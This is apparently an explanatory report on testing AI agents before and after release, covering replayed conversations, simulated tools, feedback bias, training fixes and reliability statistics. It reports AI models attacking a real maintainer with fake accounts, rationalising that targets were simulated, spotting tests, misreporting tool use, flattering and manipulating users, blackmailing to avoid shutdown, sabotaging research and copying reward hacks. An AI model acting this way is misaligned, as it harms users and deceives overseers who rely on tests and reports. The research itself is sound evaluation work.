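The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered a separate incident in its own tests that July. Unlike Anthropic's testers, AISI had given the models internet access on purpose. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

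Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute replayed the incident with simulated tools. During long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the situation.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested this way frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

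Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real or simulated, and all of them favored "simulated". For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI assistants, but human programmers who use AI assistants also have such files.

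The two investigations got somewhat different results on how much a plain statement helps. In Anthropic's replay, the statement stopped the original plan completely. In AISI's, even 16 edits made no difference, though a direct instruction worked most of the time. One possible reason is that Anthropic put its statement just before the decision, whereas AISI put its information in a summary of earlier work. The replays were also simulations, so a model that suspected it was in a simulation was right, and they can't fully reproduce what the model would have done with the same information during the real incident.

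Even so, the results change how developers should interpret misconduct in a simulation. If Mythos 5 attacks just as often when the evidence indicates that its target is real, then m_test and m_real are close for this behavior, and a simulated attack is fairly good evidence of what the model would do to a real target. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a problem even when the model states that it is in a simulation.

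The results also weaken the argument that real-world practice makes a model more careful because the stakes are real. Real stakes won't have that effect if the model explains them away, as Mythos 5 did for hours while connected to the real internet.

### Are newer models better, or better at spotting tests?

AISI also built 100 simulated security exercises to see how often models would attack outsiders.

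| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is genuine.

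The figure for GPT-6 Astra may be wrong in the other direction. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might attack less often if it thought the results were real. The same exercises may therefore make some models look safer than they are and GPT-6 Astra look more dangerous than it is.

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than it looks because, when it didn't attack, the reasons it gave in its reasoning were mostly practical obstacles. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's reasons might get past the obstacles.

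### Replaying real conversations

If models recognize invented situations, developers can give them recorded ones instead. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which tests an unreleased model on conversations that people have already had with an older one:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow this use, with identifying details removed.
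2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misconduct.
4. Another model counts each known kind, and the researchers use its frequency as a forecast for the new model.
5. After release, they measure the same behaviors in real use and compare.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they preregistered forecasts for 20 kinds of misconduct, including lying about tool use and producing forbidden sexual content. They fixed these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results, and later updated their software. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

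They measured the error as a ratio:

error = the larger of (predicted rate / actual rate) and (actual rate / predicted rate)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. For a behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

A median of 1.5 is less impressive if rates seldom change much from one model to the next. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model was a strong rival. The simulation beat it for 11 of the 20 behaviors and was no better overall. But for behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it won 8 times out of 11, and these are the ones that developers most need to know about. Among changes of that size, it also predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time,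 compared with 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. (This comparison covers only forbidden content.)

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the software used for the replay and the software behind ChatGPT. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

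The replays were much harder to recognize than ordinary tests. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. So *a* and *b* in the formula above are almost equal, and recognition can't distort the result much, even if the model would behave quite differently in an obvious test.

Researchers outside OpenAI can do something similar with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and found an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

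### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent that edits files and uses websites is harder to replay than a chatbot. A new model connected to live systems could cause the damage researchers are trying to predict, but without that connection they need another way to supply the results of its actions.

OpenAI used a language model to simulate the results of an agent's tool calls in about 120,000 recorded coding sessions by its own employees. For example, if the agent searched a file, the simulating model wrote what the search would have returned. To make the results realistic, OpenAI gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services.

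They then gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the simulated version fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate was 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. A stronger judge might still notice differences, and the original session helps less when the new model acts quite differently from the old one.

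### Copying a business at a chosen moment

Andon Labs uses a related method to find out how often something that happened once in a real business would happen again. Running hundreds of similar businesses wouldn't be practical, and an entirely invented business might look like a test to the AI.

Andon Labs copies a live business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has done so far, and simulates what happens next. After Gemini played a Nazi marching song on the radio, the company repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of the replays and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

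The original incident was therefore probably not a fluke for Gemini, though Andon Labs tested only one request. 25 replays are also too few to show that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would always refuse. Like Mythos 5, Gemini did not always act on a problem it recognized. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned the song's history and the need for care, but it played the song anyway.

Petersson reports that agents in copied businesses show much less awareness of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. In those turns, nearly all of the agent's evidence comes from its real history, and errors in the simulation have had little time to appear. On stage, he asked a copy of the San Francisco store's agent whether it was in a simulation, and it answered that it was running a real store. This is weak evidence, because the answer doesn't show whether the agent could have told the difference if it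 had checked.

### Making invented tests more realistic

Developers can't replay a dangerous situation that has never been recorded, so they still need invented ones. In an automated audit, one language model simulates the user and the computer system while the model being tested tries to do a job. Petri, an open-source auditing program, works this way.

Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real material from coding assistants, including their standing instructions, tool descriptions and existing code. In scenarios that tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cheat on an impossible programming task, the average realism win rate, which measures how often a judge failed to identify the test, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The model didn't cheat significantly more or less often. This suggests that recognizing the test had little effect on its cheating, but the judge still identified the test about two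 times out of three, so the audits may not have been realistic enough to change the model's behavior.

More realistic material helped less when the scenario itself was implausible. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the realism win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding real material brought it to 19.3%.

When Kissane and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with each other, it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as tests. If other models share this bias, they are most likely to mistake a real situation for a test when it is strange or dangerous. The 5.4% average for ChatGPT conversations could then be far too low for the situations that matter most.

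Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to improve the auditor's behavior as well as its materials. Before each step, the auditor wrote several versions of what it would do next. A copy of the tested model criticized them, the auditor revised them, and the copy chose the version that looked most like real use. This raised the realism win rate for all four models:

| Tested model | Ordinary audit | Revised audit |
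|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still easily recognize the revised audits. Making the audits more realistic also moved them away from what the researchers meant to test. This drift was worst for GPT-5.5, whose criticisms mentioned the audit's purpose in only about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

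The more realistic audits also revealed different kinds of misconduct. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 lost points mostly for drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took such steps less often when the situation was less extreme. Sonnet 4.6 refused obviously harmful requests but more often went along with harm that came up gradually in routine work. A developer who used only the ordinary audits would have worried about the wrong failures. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that using the same computing power for longer audits uncovered more misconduct but made the audits less realistic, so developers may need both kinds.

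### What a recording can't supply

Deployment Simulation tests one reply at a time. The user's next message in the recording was a response to the old model, so OpenAI discards it. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they first tried simulating the rest of the conversation. But later reactions matter more for an agent that runs a shop, and researchers have to simulate them whenever the new system acts differently from the recording, as they do when replaying a self-driving car's trips.

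Users also try things with a more capable model that they never attempted with the previous one, so the old conversations don't contain these requests. The results for GPT-5 models show that the method can handle modest changes between similar releases, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that it could handle a sudden large increase in capability.

Replaying conversations can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a service handled a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Researchers could replay more conversations or concentrate on risky ones, but this wouldn't help with a failure that depends on a capability that earlier models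 lacked.

A replay also has no consequences. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens its AI customer-service agents in simulation. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the screening has caught faulty tool calls before they reached customers. But any tool that would change a record or have an outside effect returns an invented result. The simulation therefore doesn't test delays, stored data or the effects of the agent's actions, so Nubank still evaluates its agents with real customers before deciding whether to deploy them.

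## When does experience build judgment, and when does it teach the wrong lesson?

People usually learn judgment from the consequences of their actions, but some learn much more than others. An experienced nurse may notice that a newborn is getting sick before any test shows it, while a stock picker with 20 years in the job may do no better than a beginner.

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied skilled decisions in jobs such as firefighting. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must have stable regularities, so that what a person notices now helps predict what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn those regularities from prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people who have learned a false pattern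 can feel just as sure. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under particular conditions.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment *kind* if it provides accurate, reliable feedback, and *wicked* if feedback is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) repeats his example of weather forecasting, which is kind because forecasters soon find out whether it rained. Hogarth and two colleagues later defined a kind environment as one where the situations people learn in closely match the situations where they apply what they learned. By that definition, a robot trial with an operator always on call could be wicked even with perfectly accurate feedback, if customers will use the robot without an operator. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019)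 applies the distinction between kind and wicked environments to engineering.

### A robot, a shop and a medical adviser

These ideas come from research on people, but they concern the information a learner gets, so they should apply to machines too.

| Job | Stable patterns to learn? | Prompt and clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot folding a shirt | Yes, cloth behaves much the same from day to day | Yes, within minutes |
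| Robot when a child holds the sleeve | Some, though children differ | Only if someone counts upsetting the child as a bad result |
| Shop manager | Some, but tastes and competitors change | Sales figures arrive quickly, but many things affect them |
| Medical adviser | Yes, symptoms help predict illnesses | Rarely, since most people never report what happened next |

A system that learns by averaging feedback over many attempts faces two kinds of error:

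average feedback = true value of the action + bias + noise

Unpredictable events mostly add noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n over *n* independent attempts. They slow learning down without making it wrong in the long run. By a common rule of thumb, the number of attempts needed to tell two actions apart is about

n ≈ 16 × (σ/d)² for each action

where d is the true difference between them and σ is the standard deviation of the results. Suppose one way of folding saves 5 seconds and folding times vary by 20. The robot needs about 256 attempts of each kind. At the pace of the 96-robot fleet, that would take less than half an hour. Now suppose a new way of arranging a shop adds $100 a week to a profit that varies by $500. The manager needs 400 weeks of each arrangement, or more than 15 years altogether, and by then the customers will have changed. A chain of 800 similar shops could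 find out in a week, unless the shops share the same bad weather.

Unpredictability helps only when outcomes still depend enough on the system's actions. In an unscripted shop, an agent can face a problem nobody anticipated, but a month's revenue may not show whether the agent handled it well.

When feedback is biased, more experience makes the system surer of the wrong answer. Imagine that 1,000 people ask a medical adviser about a headache, and one of them has a brain hemorrhage. A careless version of the adviser tells everyone to rest. A careful version sends the 50 people with the most worrying symptoms to the hospital, including the one with the hemorrhage. If the other 49 resent a wasted night in the emergency room and everyone else is satisfied, the careful version gets 951 good ratings and 49 bad ones. The careless version gets 999 good ratings, because the patient with the hemorrhage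 never leaves one. Training on these ratings would favor the careless version, even with a million more patients.

### When users reward the wrong answer

OpenAI ran into misleading feedback in April 2025. It had trained an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The resulting model was more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

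OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. A simplified reward shows how that can happen. Let w be the weight on user ratings:

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × user rating

Suppose training gives the user rating a weight of w and the main score a weight of 1 − w. An honest answer has a main score of 0.8 and a user rating of 0.6, while a flattering one has 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66 at w = 0.4 but loses by 0.68 to 0.74 at w = 0.6. Developers could raise w several times without seeing any harm, then make training favor the flattering answer with one more small increase.

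Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The new model did well, but the comparison relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same signal that had probably skewed the training, so the trial was poorly suited to catching the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have supported their impression, and it sided with the users.

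OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see problems in the model's behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when users' reactions look good.

A model can also learn to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. One model advised a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week.

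Average ratings would hide this, and a spot check might miss it. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of theirs. The researchers also tried mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out harmful examples. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

Real people can also prefer advice that makes them behave worse. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. Flattering advice about a personal conflict left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, but they still rated it as better advice.

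Expert reviewers are harder to win over, but an agent's account of its own work can still mislead them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI write-ups that convinced AI reviewers an agent had accomplished something it hadn't, sometimes even when the reviewers had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. One researcher observed this but didn't measure how often it happens. Still, if developers used such reviews as a reward, they would be training agents to write convincing reports.

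### Does a correction fix the cause?

Accurate feedback can still teach a system the wrong lesson. Suppose engineers correct a robot for pulling a sleeve out of a child's hand. The robot might learn to let go whenever a person is holding the cloth, or it might learn to let go of sleeves. Both rules fit the correction, but a robot that learned the second could still pull a towel out of someone's hand.

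In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could learn different values from that training, depending on which principles they had read about.

Anthropic found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. The test averaged the model's rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Amounts of training text are given in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

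| What the training examples contained | Tokens | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with Claude acting well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with Claude also reasoning about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

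Training on thousands of examples of the right action, in situations very similar to the test, helped only modestly. Adding the reasons for those actions helped a lot. But training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits, which covered a wider range of behavior. The model trained on giving advice did best in those audits, although none of its training examples put Claude itself in a dilemma.

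The advice had to be good for the training to help much. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. It had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in unfamiliar situations, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that developers who train on the test lose a way to detect the broader problem without having solved it.

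In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI had less success with a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear once the model had also learned to reason. In realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. OpenAI used different documents and a different model from Anthropic, and either could explain the different result.

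Even at Anthropic, the advice experiment may not be typical. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A year after the blackmail case, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described four more such failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

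Some repairs do work outside the conditions they were developed in. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems already had public tests, and a newly discovered failure of judgment in a café would not.

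OpenAI has also reported broad improvements from reinforcement learning that rewards traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training examples weren't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

### Catching a cheat may not stop it spreading

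Many agents now work in teams and read each other's work, so one agent's mistake can influence the others even after a reviewer has caught it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct solution could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

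Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When it worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted".

Rejecting the cheat helped, but many later agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agent in each case saw the cheat and the verdict, and 59 of the 172 (34%) still cheated. In another experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, and copying fell from 96% to 68%.

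Vaid offers two explanations that could both be right. The first is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and some cited it as their reason for copying the cheat. The second is that the cheat shows agents code that passes after they have seen every honest solution fail. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method and copy it.

Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record carried no labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated, but that fell to 18 when an honest teammate sent a message naming the faulty test and the rule. In a separate comparison of warned agents, 82% cheated if the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, and 20% cheated if it had no label.

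Agents sometimes carried the habit to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on the next problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In large networks where no cheat carried an "accepted" label, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Results also depended on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

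These agents' weights were not updated, so the experiments concern what agents pick up from their surroundings. It remains unknown whether training on such records would make the cheating permanent. The experiments matter most for agents that learn through notes and shared memory, as Anthropic's shopkeeper Claudius did. Such an agent may copy the methods recorded in a log of past mistakes, even if the log seems useful to show it. RECAP also kept robots' bad attempts in its training data, but labeled them as negative.

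### When corrections should carry over

Researchers have tested some of the conditions that ought to help a correction reach new situations. Others are still conjecture.

| Condition | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The correction gives reasons as well as the right action | Misconduct fell to about 3% with reasons and 15% without | Shown on one company's test of language models |
| Training situations vary | Adding unused tools and more varied instructions to safety training sped up improvement | Shown, with a small effect |
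| The system has already learned the relevant principles | Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues found benefits; OpenAI found little | Disputed |
| Feedback measures results instead of approval | Rewarding approval taught models to manipulate simulated users | Harm from approval shown; better judgment from measuring results is conjecture |
| Other agents never see the rejected example | Vaid proposes testing this | Conjecture |
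| The correction comes from a real incident | None of these studies compared real incidents with invented ones | Conjecture |

The last condition matters most for real-world practice. Robots have improved by practicing on their own mistakes, but mainly at jobs where a rater can check the result. The advice that worked well for Claude involved invented dilemmas and no real experience. Real incidents might still be valuable because they include cases nobody would invent, such as the café agent's order of 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. An agent trained only on the corrected order may learn not to buy eggs, but if engineers also explain why the order was wrong, it may learn to check what a kitchen can cook before buying anything.

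## How much can a clean record in real testing prove?

Suppose engineers have corrected a shop agent's mistakes, and it then makes 1,000 decisions with no new serious mistakes. That is encouraging, but an agent that still has a serious fault could do the same by luck. A short calculation shows how often the agent could still make serious mistakes.

Let p be the probability that any one decision goes seriously wrong. Assume that p stays the same and that the decisions are independent. The chance of a clean record over n decisions is then (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

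(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the *rule of three* to set an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record, dividing three by the number of decisions. For 1,000 clean decisions, the bound is 0.3%, or three serious mistakes per 1,000. The agent's actual failure rate may be far lower, but an agent with a rate above 0.3% would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* because some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

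To show that it fails less than once in a million decisions, an agent must make three million decisions without a failure. A shop agent that makes 100 decisions a day would take 82 years to reach that number. If it failed once along the way, it would need about 4.7 million decisions in total.

### Driving 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would need

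n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to match humans | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million (12.5 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million (2 months) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
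| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million (1 month) | 65 million (3 years) |

The last column allows for some failures. Its figures are for cars that really are 20% safer than human drivers and a test with an 80% chance of showing this. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety before release by test-driving alone. Their timescales depend on fleet size. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered almost 275 million miles, but as a working taxi service and with a series of software versions.

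### Software that may fail once in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades earlier. For critical systems in civil aircraft, the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure.

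In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test the reliability of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

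Engineers usually fix faults as they find them, but the frequent faults show up early, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement in six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

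Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no other evidence should expect after a clean record. If a system has run for time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. Suppose 20 robots work in homes for three weeks without a serious accident, and the company then releases 2,000. The larger fleet will match the trial's total operating time in about five hours, so the observer should give even odds that the first serious accident will happen by then.

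### Evidence from outside the trial

Nobody really starts with no other evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reworked the RAND problem for a developer who already has some confidence that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. They then assumed the worst that this belief allows, which is that the cars either just reach that goal or are barely worse than humans. Each clean mile shifts the odds towards the goal:

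odds after n miles ≈ odds before × e^((p − ε)n)

Here p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the goal. To be 95% confident, the developer needs odds of 19 to 1. If it starts at 90% confidence, or 9 to 1, the miles only have to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million. If it starts at 10%, or 1 to 9, the miles have to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million.

The argument then depends on whether the developer's 90% confidence is justified. A good record with earlier products might justify it. If all n of them met the target, and the developer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the developer would need eight successes to reach 90%. The products would have to be similar, and the developer would need evidence that all eight had met the target.

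Milder incidents offer another way around the problem because they happen more often:

rate of serious failures = rate of mild ones × share that turn serious

A trial can measure the first factor fairly quickly, but the developer usually has to take the second from elsewhere. Human drivers have about one death for every 174 reported crashes, but a car that rarely scrapes a bumper and fails to recognize pedestrians at night would have many more deaths per crash. Similarly, counting surplus napkins would not have predicted that the café's agent would write to officials under a colleague's name.

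Another problem with near misses is that someone has to define them. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers take over. Takeovers may become rarer because the car has improved or because its drivers have come to trust it. What the log records also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log counts errors without recording which kind they were, even a cautious analysis can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

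Testing faster than real time helps with some systems. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that receives one input a month, and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, could show the required reliability in 16 days. A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second would still need more than a million years. A shop agent receives inputs at a rate closer to the first program's, and developers can run many copies at once, but somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective, says that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt had moved to whether the test equipment and its way of checking answers could be trusted.

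The remaining option is to argue from the system's design that failures will be rare, but adding redundant programs helps less when they tend to fail together. If three programs vote on every action, and each fails independently once in a million times, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for every version. Copies of one language model probably share even more weaknesses, as Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its AI chief executive did.

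A simple, separate safeguard is more convincing than a clean test record. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed other protection as well. The equivalent for a shop agent is a spending limit that the bank enforces. Engineers can check the limit thoroughly because it is so simple. It works however badly the agent reasons, but it doesn't prevent failures that cost no money.

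### Why the trials are worth less than they seem

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but mistakes tend to come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons. A system may enter a run of similar inputs that it handles badly, one error may corrupt its memory and cause others, or conditions may steadily get worse. A common rough correction replaces n with a smaller number:

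effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of decisions in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. If the shop agent makes its 1,000 decisions over ten days, 100 a day, and ρ is 0.1, they count as only about 92 independent decisions, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 3.3%.

Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but they also found cases in which a record with no failures should inspire less confidence than a record with a few. A possible explanation is that a perfect run may mean the system has met only easy conditions, while a few isolated failures suggest that it has been through varied conditions and recovered.

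Developers also tend to start with easy environments. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 easy cases and once in 1,000 hard ones. If 1% of the trial's cases are hard, the agent fails about once in 50,000 cases. If 20% are hard after release, it fails about once in 4,800, even though the agent hasn't changed.

A clean record still counts for something when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. If we assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

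Software updates weaken a record in the same way. Zhao and colleagues imagined that one version of a car's software had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to meet the target in their earlier example. If the developer is certain that the next version is no worse, it needs no more miles. If it is 99% sure, it needs 19 million more, and if it is 80% sure, 170 million more. The last figure is higher than 69 million because the developer's confidence in the new version rests only on a comparison with the old one.

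Even 80% may be too high. Waymo's school-bus fault came with an update, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix can do unlimited harm, and that in some large, old systems a fix was eventually as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires a developer to test the same version of the software that its reliability claim covers. This means that using a real-world trial to improve a system conflicts with using it to show the system is safe, because engineers lose part of the safety record each time they fix a mistake.

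### The world after release

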